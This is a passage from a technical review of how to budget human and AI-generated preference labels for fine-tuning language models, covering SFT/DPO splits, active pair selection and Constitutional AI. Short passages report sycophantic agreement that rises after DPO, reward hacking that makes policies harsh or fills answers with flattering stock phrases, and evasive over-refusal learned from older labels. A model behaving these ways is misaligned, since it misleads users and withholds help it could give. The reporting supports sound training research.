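Banerjee and colleagues trained three pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B. They trained each one with SFT on the chosen responses in a dataset of preference pairs, then with DPO on those pairs. The two tasks were giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts.

The human data for helpfulness came from HelpSteer3, HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a collection of Reddit comments. The human data for summaries came from TL;DR, a dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts.

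Two open models generated and labelled the synthetic data. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 played a user with a randomly assigned persona, wrote the conversation or Reddit post, and then wrote two candidate responses. Qwen-3-32B compared the two responses 32 times in random order, and the one it picked more often became the chosen response.

The team priced human pairs at $1.30 each, roughly Ganguli and colleagues' $60,000 divided by the number of conversations in their dataset. Synthetic pairs cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 each for summaries, including generation and labelling.

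| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 77 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $500 | 385 | 49,000 | 25,800 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The experiment used budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for both kinds of data, and a budget of $13,000 for human data only. (The $500 row is for illustration.) A separate judge model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each trained model's responses to 2,048 test prompts with reference responses, which were the chosen responses from the HH-RLHF and TL;DR test sets.

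### Most of the synthetic budget went on votes

Generating all the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67, about 98.5% of the total. For summaries, judging accounted for more than 99% of the cost. The team reduced the cost by filtering out about half of the generated conversations before judging.

Thirty-two votes per pair was probably more than necessary, since a single vote agreed with the majority about 92% of the time for helpfulness and 88% for summaries. Labelling all 105,000 helpfulness pairs with one vote each would have cost less than $50. Lee and colleagues found that combining repeated judgements lowered agreement with people.

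The money might have been better spent on a stronger generator. With two votes per pair, one in each order, and a generator that cost 20 times as much per token, the dataset would still have cost only about $377. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the quality of their synthetic data limited performance, and they note that a stronger generator might raise that limit.

### Early gains and a late challenge

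Most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent for helpfulness and the first $100 for summaries. Performance then levelled off or fell. For example, Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget.

The share of Olmo's responses that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5% at the same point. This share is easy to measure, and a sudden rise is a good reason to run a full evaluation. A steady share does not mean that further training is safe, because the win rate sometimes fell when the share changed only slightly.

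Small amounts of human data, up to 769 HelpSteer3 pairs, hardly changed the models' helpfulness. With 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000, Llama and Qwen did better than with any amount of synthetic data, but Olmo did not. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% at its best synthetic budget.

The paper describes the extra cost of human data on helpfulness as "roughly two orders of magnitude" in one place and more than one order of magnitude in another. The human budget of $13,000 was about 30 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data already did well, and 13 times the largest synthetic budget. The experiment had no human helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have matched synthetic data well below $13,000.

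### When a little human data made Qwen worse

Unlike the other two models, Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training. Small amounts of human data damaged this ability.

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
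| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A model that imitated the TL;DR summaries perfectly would win about half its comparisons, because the reference summaries come from the same dataset. The fall to 20% suggests that Qwen lost its old way of summarising before it learned the new one. Banerjee and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

The training settings may have contributed. Every run used batches of 16 examples and made two passes over the data in each stage, so 77 pairs gave about 10 updates per stage, 769 pairs gave just under 100, and 98,000 synthetic pairs gave more than 12,000. A team with 300 pairs would normally try more passes and several learning rates, and might get better results. The thousands of extra updates may explain why Olmo got worse with more synthetic data. The same uncertainty applies to Saeidi and colleagues' finding that smaller training sets worked best.

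A team with a few hundred pairs should at least include the untrained model in its tests. In this experiment, untrained Qwen summarised better than any version trained on less than $7,800 of human data.

### Different labels on different responses

The human and synthetic datasets differ in who wrote the responses as well as in who labelled them, so it is hard to attribute the result to the AI labels. Tülu 3 had already learned from about a million demonstrations, and a pretrained model that imitates thousands of its responses indirectly gains much of that training. $100 buys 9,800 examples of a trained assistant's responses, compared with 77 examples from the human dataset.

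Every run combined SFT and DPO, so the win rates don't show how much the preference labels added. Choosing the preferred responses at random would test this. If performance stayed near its peak, the $16 spent on writing conversations mattered much more than the $1,053 spent on judging them. This is plausible because Sharma and colleagues found that SFT on a strong model's answers often left little for the preference stage to improve.

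The choice of reference responses also limits what human data could achieve on summaries. TL;DR dates from 2020, and a model that learns to write just like its chosen summaries scores about 50%. DPO can raise that score, but the human-trained models had to write better summaries than the ones they were trained on. The synthetic data did not have this limit, because Tülu could write summaries that the judge preferred to the old ones. Human labels on pairs of Tülu's summaries might have worked as well as Qwen's labels, or better.

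This may also explain why HH-RLHF did worse than HelpSteer3 on HH-RLHF's own test prompts. Wang and colleagues say HH-RLHF's responses come from a narrow range of models that are weak by current standards, so a model trained to imitate those responses is unlikely to improve on them.

For helpfulness, the synthetic data also had the advantage of resembling the test much more closely than HelpSteer3 did. The team showed the generator a sample conversation from HH-RLHF as a guide to format and length, then filtered the results to match that dataset's lengths. The synthetic examples averaged 180 tokens, the same as HH-RLHF, while HelpSteer3's averaged 1,052.

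For most teams, the practical alternative is to start from a free, open model that already follows instructions, such as Tülu. The early gains from synthetic data would then probably be much smaller, because such a model would already have learned most of what the first few hundred dollars of data taught the model used here.

### How far to trust the evaluator

To check gpt-oss-20b, two of the study's authors each judged 50 comparisons per task.

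| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| First person and judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second person and judge | 76% | 66% |

With 50 comparisons, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The people agreed least on summaries, the task on which human data never caught up. Their Cohen's kappa there was only 0.21, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

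Random mistakes by the judge cannot easily explain Llama's 13-point gap on summaries, because they would pull both win rates towards 50% and shrink the gap. A bias shared by Qwen-3-32B, which chose the training labels, and gpt-oss-20b, which judged the results, could explain it. Different companies built the two models, but both may favour the same style of writing. Testing this would require people to judge enough responses from the human-trained and synthetic-trained models separately, and 50 comparisons per task are too few.

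Response length may have biased the judge in opposite directions on the two tasks. For helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data averaged 82 tokens per response and those trained on HelpSteer3 averaged 288, so a judge with the usual preference for long answers would have favoured the human data. For summaries, the judge was instructed to put conciseness and correct format ahead of accuracy and coverage. This probably favoured the synthetic data, because models trained on it averaged 92 tokens and those trained on TL;DR averaged 213.

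### What if human labels cost something else?

Banerjee and colleagues repeated the comparison with human data priced from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair and reached the same conclusions. Actual prices vary far more. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair reported for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 10,000 pairs would cost $1,000 to $7,000. At $0.10 per pair, $1,000 of human data would beat $1,000 of synthetic data on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, if such quick judgements were as good as HelpSteer3's.

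HelpSteer3, the only human source that caught up with the machine-made data, probably cost several times more than the study assumed. Each pair had three to five judgements, so at $1.30 per judgement, 10,000 pairs would cost $39,000 to $65,000.

But a team building a general assistant can use HelpSteer3's human labels for free, because anyone can download the dataset and its licence allows commercial use. The $13,000 figure is more relevant to a team whose task no public dataset covers, and it is almost certainly too low for specialist work such as the hospital's.

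### Why mixtures disappointed

Banerjee and colleagues also divided a $13,000 budget between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Synthetic pairs still outnumbered human pairs in the helpfulness mixtures because they cost so much less. At a 99:1 split, the budget covers 9,900 human pairs and about 12,700 synthetic ones.

The mixture nearly always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. When trained on a mixture, Llama produced summaries that won 52% to 56% of comparisons, below the best results for human data (59%) and synthetic data (72%). Even the mixture with the least synthetic data included $130 worth of it, and synthetic data alone had produced most of its improvement within the first $100. Adding almost 10,000 human pairs therefore seems to have made the summaries worse by this measure, perhaps because the model was learning to imitate two kinds of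 summary and the judge preferred one of them.

The result is weaker evidence against combining human and AI labels on the same responses. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues got better labels by training a router to decide whether a person or a language model should label each item. Xia and colleagues' correction uses human labels to measure the AI judge's bias.

### Human datasets differ from one another

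After training on SHP, all three models gave less helpful answers than before. SHP's labels come from Reddit votes, not from annotators comparing pairs of comments. A comment counts as preferred to another on the same post if it was posted later, and so had less time to collect votes, but still has a higher score.

Banerjee and colleagues tried to clean the data by keeping only four forums (academia, baking, engineering and philosophy), following *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026). They also took at most one pair per post and required the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score. SHP still fell short in every model family. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that votes reward visibility and humour as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments are poor examples of how an assistant should write.

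*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. Its method finds recurring differences between paired responses and tests which ones predict the labels. After allowing for length, Reddit comments were 10 points more likely to be preferred if they offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance, and 7 points more likely if they used informal language or slang. In contrast, annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked informality and jokes.

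Paid annotation varies in quality too. For high-priority tasks in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) relied on about 30 regular workers. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80% to 85% of that group's comparisons in a typical week, and their pay per task encouraged quick conversations. Agreement on the helpfulness data was 63%. If all pairs were equally hard, about one label in four would go against the majority view.

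For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. They calculated it after removing outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs, so it reflects the finished dataset more than how often its annotators agreed.

Some human ratings may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives an example from PRISM in which one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

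Combining good datasets can cause problems when their annotators had different preferences. Movva and colleagues found that people on Arena were 31 points less likely to choose a response that refused the request, but annotators for HH-RLHF were 14 points less likely to choose one that complied with a violent or illegal request. Training on both therefore gives a model conflicting signals about refusal. Relabelling the harmful examples in the Arena data raised a safety score by 37% without reducing overall performance.

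Part of Movva and colleagues' method needs only the paired responses, so the hospital could use it to see how its pairs differ before asking doctors to label them. If both answers to each question recommend the same treatment in different tones, the doctors' labels can teach the model about tone but very little about treatment.

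## Dividing a small budget and choosing what to label

A team with a fixed annotation budget has to decide how many demonstrations and how many comparisons to buy, and which responses to compare. For a model that has had only pretraining, the evidence favours starting with demonstrations and adding comparisons once the budget exceeds about 1,000 examples. With DPO, the model learns most from comparisons between responses that differ clearly in quality. Several methods sharply reduce the number of labels needed, but they add other burdens, and few of the tests cover budgets of only a few thousand labels.

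### Demonstrations before comparisons

*Balancing the Budget* reports more than 1,000 training runs that divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference pairs. Each demonstration or pair counted as one example, and demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each budget. The team applied SFT and then DPO to pretrained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

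Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. At larger budgets, splits with more comparisons did better. On every task except instruction following, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. The pattern was similar when KTO replaced DPO.

A demonstration gives the model a target for every token of a response, whereas the label on a pair holds at most one bit. This could explain why demonstrations work better when examples are few. The training settings may also have limited DPO's performance at small budgets. With 500 pairs, two passes in batches of 16 give only about 60 updates, and DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's.

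Demonstrations and comparisons rarely cost the same. The team paid GPT-4o $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration and $0.0011 for each comparison. For human labour, they estimate that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison, which is probably too low for experts. If a doctor needs half an hour to write a careful answer and seven minutes to compare two, the ratio is about four to one. The team also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Beyond some initial SFT, extra demonstrations were worth buying only at small budgets or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

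None of this helps the hospital much, because its $500 would not pay for even the smallest budget in the experiments, 100 examples.

### Why comparisons alone failed at mathematics

In *Balancing the Budget*, running DPO directly on a pretrained model gave little or no improvement in the smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics even with 10,000 pairs. The paper calls this the cold-start problem. Spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO raised GSM8K results by 15–20%.

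The team read 50 responses to see what had gone wrong. The pretrained model often gave only a final answer, even when instructed to give numbered steps. In one question, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the correct price for the boots is $104.

- The pretrained model replied that the boots cost $200.
- After DPO on 10,000 pairs, the model wrote numbered steps but repeated the same meaningless sum until it stopped.
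- After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, the format was right, but the model subtracted the $5 instead of adding it and answered $94.
- After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations and DPO on 9,000 pairs, the model solved the problem.

Much of this is due to the reference model. The best policy under DPO multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), so a response that the reference model almost never writes needs a very high reward to become common. Suppose a pretrained model writes a worked solution once in a million attempts and a bare answer the rest of the time. With β = 0.1, the worked solution needs a reward 1.38 points higher to become as common as the bare answer (0.1 × log 1,000,000 ≈ 1.38). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means winning about 80% of comparisons. If SFT first makes worked solutions as common as bare answers, any advantage in reward is enough to make them more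 common. Reducing β also weakens the reference model's influence, and doing so slightly improved the mathematics results.

Another possible explanation is how the pairs were made. A Llama model already trained on 1,000 worked solutions wrote both responses in each mathematics pair, so most pairs probably compared one worked solution with another. Because DPO learns from the difference between two responses, such pairs can teach a model which worked solution is better, but teach it little about whether to write one at all.

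This design also favours the mixed budget. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama closely resembles the model that wrote the pairs, so the pairs are almost on-policy for it but far off-policy for the pretrained model. The budget for DPO alone also does not count the 1,000 demonstrations needed to create its pairs.

A team that starts from an open model already trained to follow instructions will usually avoid the cold start, unless its task needs an unfamiliar format. The team can check by sampling a few dozen responses. If none resembles what it wants, it should buy some demonstrations before any comparisons.

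### How exact does the split have to be?

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for the range of splits that work nearly as well as the best one. They used the same four tasks and mostly the same datasets, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples.

A split counts as near-optimal if its score is within a chosen percentage of the best score. If the best split reaches 60% accuracy, every split that reaches at least 54% is near-optimal at a 10% tolerance. At this tolerance, the near-optimal splits covered 55–75% of the possible range for most tasks. The pattern was similar when GRPO replaced DPO, though the results were noisier.

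A 10% tolerance is generous, however, because six points of accuracy is far more than the 0.7 points that separated PPO from DPO on average in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. A wide range of near-optimal splits can also mean that training achieved little. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 for helpfulness before training and 2.3 after, so almost any split looked near-optimal.

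The range generally widened with model size, partly because larger models score higher, which makes a 10% margin larger. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed margin based on the smallest model's score, the range for mathematics narrowed as the Llama models grew, and only one of the five splits qualified at 8 billion parameters.

Relative prices also affect how much the split matters. The range of good splits widened when demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as comparisons. When a demonstration cost half as much as a comparison, the range for mathematics shrank to a single split in the smallest model and stayed narrow in the largest. A team that gets cheap demonstrations from a language model but pays people for comparisons should therefore choose its split with more care.

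### Finding the split with a small model

Wang and colleagues recommend testing five splits on the smallest model in a family, then using the middle of the near-optimal range for the larger model. This gave a near-optimal split for the larger model in 94.3% of cases at a 5% tolerance and 97.1% at a 10% tolerance. The table compares how often splits transferred from a small model and an even split of the budget were near-optimal for the larger model.

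| Task and model family | Half and half, 5% tolerance | From small model, 5% tolerance | Half and half, 10% tolerance | From small model, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 20% | 95% | 70% | 100% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 40% | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The five small runs cost about $2 with 10,000 examples each. The procedure saves computing power but not human labels, which cost far more. To decide how to divide 10,000 labels, a team would need 10,000 demonstrations for the run without comparisons and 10,000 pairs for the run without demonstrations, which is twice its budget. A team could run the test on a public dataset for a similar task, but the experiments do not show that the best split for one task is also the best for another.

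The analysis of model size and transfer also excludes budgets below 5,000 examples. Results at those budgets were unstable, and the ranking of the splits changed from one budget to the next, especially for instruction following with Llama and mathematics with Qwen. When the researchers included budgets from 1,000 examples upwards, the trends were weaker but still visible. The finding that the exact split hardly matters therefore does not extend to the budgets of most small teams.

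Neither study offers a dependable rule for budgets between 1,000 and 5,000 examples. A team in this range could decide the split as it goes. It could buy a few hundred demonstrations, train on them, and then add comparisons in batches for as long as each batch improves results on held-out prompts.

### Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality

Once a team has decided how many comparisons to buy, it can choose which ones. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe a system that makes this choice repeatedly as labels arrive, an approach known as active learning. For each batch of 64 prompts, the system does the following:

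1. Thirty open models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt.
2. A reward model with 20 separate output networks scores each response. The average is the predicted score, and the spread shows how uncertain the prediction is.
3. A selection rule picks two responses to each prompt.
4. A large Qwen model scores the two responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the one with the higher average becomes the chosen response.
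5. The reward model trains on the new pairs before the next batch.

The team proposed two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, for choosing pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. DRTS draws a random score for each response from its uncertainty range and picks the response with the highest score. It then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible score gap within those ranges. Suppose the predicted scores are 4.0 ± 0.3 for response A, 3.5 ± 1.2 for B and 1.5 ± 0.2 for C. The largest possible gap is 4.3 − 1.3 = 3.0 between A and C, and 4.7 − 1.3 = 3.4 between B and C. DeltaUCB therefore sends B and C to the labeller, even though A has a higher predicted score than B.

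The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on about 60,000 pairs from each rule. The table gives the average gap between the labeller's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, then the gains in points over the starting model. For DPO, IPO and SimPO, the gain is averaged over four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

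| How the system picked each pair | Gap in score | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.51 | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | 0.27 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 32B over Qwen 0.6B, without a label | 1.63 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 10.0 |

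With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random pairs, so selection reduced the labels needed by more than 80%. The reduction was smaller for a reward model, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

The table also shows that a method that finds the best responses may not build useful pairs. DPO worked less well with pairs of two excellent responses than with random pairs. Picking the most uncertain comparisons was worse still, and with IPO it reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 76% to almost zero.

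### How large is the gain from selection?

DRTS beat random pairs by 8.1 points with DPO, 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO. SimPO's results had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so its gain at the full dataset size could easily be due to chance. Even with these loss functions, DRTS and DeltaUCB reached their best results with far fewer pairs than the other rules needed, and random pairs did well only in large numbers.

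SimPO on random pairs beat DPO on selected pairs, but almost entirely because of AlpacaEval. On the other three benchmarks, DPO with DRTS gained 8.3 points on average and SimPO with random pairs gained 5.7. Melikidze and colleagues tuned SimPO and settled on β = 2, whereas Li's comparison used β = 0.1. SimPO's strong results here support the suspicion that its settings caused its poor results in Li's comparison.

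The main results probably overstate the gains a little. In five repeated runs with DPO, DRTS gained 11.4 points on average and DeltaUCB 10.1, compared with 12.7 and 12.0 in the main results. The team chose each active rule's settings from 12 combinations by final score, which tends to favour lucky runs. Even at the lower figures, both rules would still be far ahead of choosing pairs at random.

Selecting which pairs to label saves money if people label them, but not if an AI does. Generating 30 responses to each of about 61,000 prompts took around 600 GPU-hours, and the system discards 28 of every 30. Generating the responses, selecting 10,000 pairs and labelling them with AI would take about 110 GPU-hours. Generating and AI-labelling 60,000 random pairs would take about 80 GPU-hours, because each prompt needs only two responses. With human labels at $1.30 each, labelling 10,000 selected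 pairs instead of 60,000 random ones would save $65,000.

Humans did not label the pairs in these experiments, and would have been slower. Ten thousand prompts in batches of 64 take more than 150 rounds, and each round depends on the previous round's labels. A team using human labellers would probably choose larger batches, which would make the system slower to adapt.

A smaller pool of models would reduce the cost of generation. DRTS gained 9.0 points with the five largest and five smallest models and 1.7 with only the 15 largest, compared with 11.2 for all 30 in the same test. The weak models are useful because they supply clearly worse responses.

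The system also depends on an existing reward model, a public Skywork model already trained on preference data. The system's 20 output networks take that model's internal features as input, and only these networks are trained further. If the features do not separate good medical advice from bad, the hospital's selections will be little better than random.

### Tournaments between near-equals

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, recommend almost the opposite kind of comparison. They borrow from the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. In their best method, Swiss InfoGain, the value of a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that one item beats the other. This is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 for one the favourite would win 90% of the time.

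They tested the method by simulation, with 100 items that each had a hidden value. The aim was to recover these values from noisy comparisons. Swiss InfoGain used just under 2,500 comparisons, and the usual method of random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better, a saving of about 86%. (In another of the paper's experiments, the tournament methods used only about 550.)

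The baseline may have been weak. The published algorithm trains the Bradley–Terry model for only 20 small steps, which may be too few to fit the data when comparisons are scarce.

A larger problem is that the simulation barely resembles a preference dataset. At 2,500 comparisons, each of the 100 items appears about 50 times. A typical preference dataset has thousands of prompts with one comparison each, and comparing responses to different prompts makes little sense. No language model was trained on the results either. The method is better suited to tasks such as ranking a fixed set of candidate models or prompt templates with a limited number of human judgements. It also needs several rounds of labelling, whereas a team can prepare random pairs in advance.

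The two studies disagree about which pairs to choose because their goals differ. Ranking items precisely depends on comparing pairs of similar quality, where the preferred item is hard to predict. DPO needs a direction for changing the policy, and pairs with a large gap in quality give a less noisy one. If 95% of people would prefer one response, the label carries only about 0.29 bits of information, so most of what the policy learns must come from the responses themselves.

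### Sending only doubtful pairs to people

A team can also have a language model label all the pairs, then pay people to correct it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *RLTHF* and look for the model's probable mistakes, whereas Miranda and colleagues' router chooses who labels each item.

A reward model trained on AI labels can be used to check those same labels. The margin for each pair is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A large positive margin means the label fits the general pattern in the data. A margin near or below zero means the pair has no strong features or its label conflicts with the pattern.

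The method sorts the pairs by margin and finds the points where the curve bends sharply. If the upper bend is at a margin of 2, the method treats labels above 2 as probably correct. It reverses labels below −2 without human review, because the reward model's scores strongly contradict them. People label pairs in order of increasing margin, starting at −2. The method then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and the most reliable AI labels, and repeats the process.

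On HH-RLHF and the TL;DR summaries, Xu and colleagues report that this approach matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. Models trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed models trained on the fully human-labelled data. Noise in the original human labels may explain the improvement, since a reward model can smooth out some of that noise. Still, 6% of a dataset the size of HH-RLHF is more than 10,000 labels, or over $13,000 at $1.30 each.

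The method assumes that the AI labeller is right about the easy pairs and that its mistakes stand out. A consistent bias breaks this assumption. If the labeller usually prefers padded answers, the reward model will learn to reward padding. Pairs in which the labeller wrongly chose the padded answer will then have large margins, and no person will see them. The method may also reverse some labels that correctly favour the short answer, because those pairs will have low margins.

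Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the high-margin pairs, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data, or fewer than ten pairs in a dataset of 10,000. A sample that small would probably expose a labeller that is wrong half the time, but not one that is wrong a fifth of the time. A team with a few hundred human labels available should use many more of them on a random sample of the pairs that look safe.

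### Pairs that need no label

If the better response is nearly always obvious, a team may not need labels. Geng and colleagues' delta learning replaces every preference label with the assumption that a stronger model's response is better than a weaker one's. The main cost is then generating the two responses.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open model of that name, explains why its developers adopted the method for their reasoning model. More SFT on solutions from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 made the model worse, which suggests it had little left to learn from imitation. The same solutions were useful again as chosen responses in DPO when the developers paired them with much worse ones. This is a cheap option for a team whose own SFT has stopped helping.

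The last row of the earlier table shows a direct test of the method. With DPO, the unlabelled Qwen pairs gave the highest average gain, although DRTS was slightly ahead when AlpacaEval was left out. With IPO and SimPO, they did worse than random pairs. The reward model gained only 10.0 points from them, compared with 27.8 from random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the same two models write every pair. If one model wrote every chosen response, a reward model may also learn to predict the labels just by recognising that model's style.

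The method does not always work with DPO either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) applied it to the prompts in a preference dataset for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, using Qwen 3 models of 4 and 0.6 billion parameters. In five sets of results, the average change over seven benchmarks ranged from −1.0% to +1.6%. Other pairs of models also gave consistently weak results.

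DPO can also increase sycophantic agreement, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and general benchmarks can miss the increase. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate more than doubled after DPO and remained high after the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO data contained 125,000 pairs ordered by model strength, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Training on only the judged pairs produced less sycophantic agreement than training on only the pairs ordered by strength.

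DPO learns any consistent difference between the two models, including differences in manner that nobody would choose to reward. A labeller can reject the stronger model's response if it flatters the user or gives in to a mistaken claim. A team using unlabelled pairs should therefore keep part of its budget for judging a sample of them, and test the trained model for habits that its main benchmarks do not measure.

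## Constitutional AI: turning written principles into training data

Constitutional AI starts with a written statement of the habits the model should learn, rather than relying on whatever habits separate a strong model from a weak one. A language model applies that statement to produce both demonstrations and preference labels. Anthropic's original version used more than 100,000 human labels, but later versions have trained small models with a few thousand examples and no human labels.

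### From draft to revision

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) aimed to train an assistant that refuses harmful requests and explains why, without people having to label harmful responses. The team started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. They wrote 16 principles for the first stage, each pairing a request for a critique with a request for a revision. In one of their examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

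1. The helpful model writes a draft, which recommends an app for the purpose.
2. The program draws a principle at random and adds its critique request, in this case to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal. The model answers that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
3. The program adds the matching request to rewrite the draft without the harmful content. The revision advises strongly against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
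4. The program draws new principles and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the prompt has four revisions.
5. A pretrained model learns by SFT to give the revised responses. The training examples leave out the draft and the critique, so the model learns to give the better answer straight away.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. In another example, about stealing from a grocery store, the first revision already condemned theft and suggested food banks. The fourth critique was that discussing illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the fourth revision dropped the statement that theft is illegal.

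Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models wrote revisions that were almost as harmless without critiques, but small models did better with them. A team using a strong model to write the revisions could therefore probably skip the critiques and generate much less text.

### From comparison to reward

In the second stage, the newly trained model generates two responses to each harmful prompt. A judge model receives the prompt, both responses and one principle drawn at random from a second set of 16. One of these principles is to choose the less harmful response, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

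Suppose one response to the wifi prompt refuses in a single sentence, and the other explains the refusal and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. If the judge gives an 80% probability that the second response is better, that figure becomes a soft label for training the reward model. The remaining steps are the same as in classic RLHF.

Asking the judge to reason before answering made it more accurate but also far too confident, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses, so the team limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which preserved the judge's choice but discarded most of its confidence. Lowering a label from 98% to 60% reduces the target gap between the two responses' reward-model scores from about 3.9 points to 0.4.

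Too much reinforcement learning still caused reward hacking. Some policies became harsh towards users, and others added stock phrases to most of their answers, such as telling users they are valued and cared for.

### The human labels that remained

| Data in the original version | Amount | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for revision, 16 for comparison | Researchers |
| Harmful prompts | 182,831 | People (42,496) and a language model (140,335) |
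| Revisions | About 731,000 | The helpful model |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 182,831 | A judge model |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | People |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | About 1.28 million | People and language models |

AI feedback replaced human labels only for harmlessness. People made all the helpfulness comparisons, and the model that wrote the drafts, critiques and revisions was also trained on human helpfulness labels. Banerjee and colleagues assumed a price of $1.30 per comparison. At that price, the 135,296 human comparisons would cost about $176,000, and human harmlessness labels would have added about $238,000. The human-written harmful prompts came from Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming data, which anyone can now download.

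Crowdworkers judged the final model more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of this advantage probably comes from a change in instructions. The evaluators were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, whereas the people who produced the older labels had picked the more harmless response. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this taught the older models to be evasive. The experiment therefore does not show how well human labels would have worked under the newer instructions.

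### Using DPO instead of a reward model

When DPO replaces the reward model, the revision stage stays the same and the judge still compares two responses under a principle. Its labels go directly into the DPO loss. The team no longer has to run reinforcement learning, but it also can't train on unlabelled prompts. In the original version of Constitutional AI, only about a quarter of the prompts used in reinforcement learning had a labelled pair.

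DPO can train on soft labels as a reward model can, with implicit rewards in place of scores. Soft labels are worth using when the judge answers without reasoning first, because Bai and colleagues got much better results with them than with hard labels in that setting.

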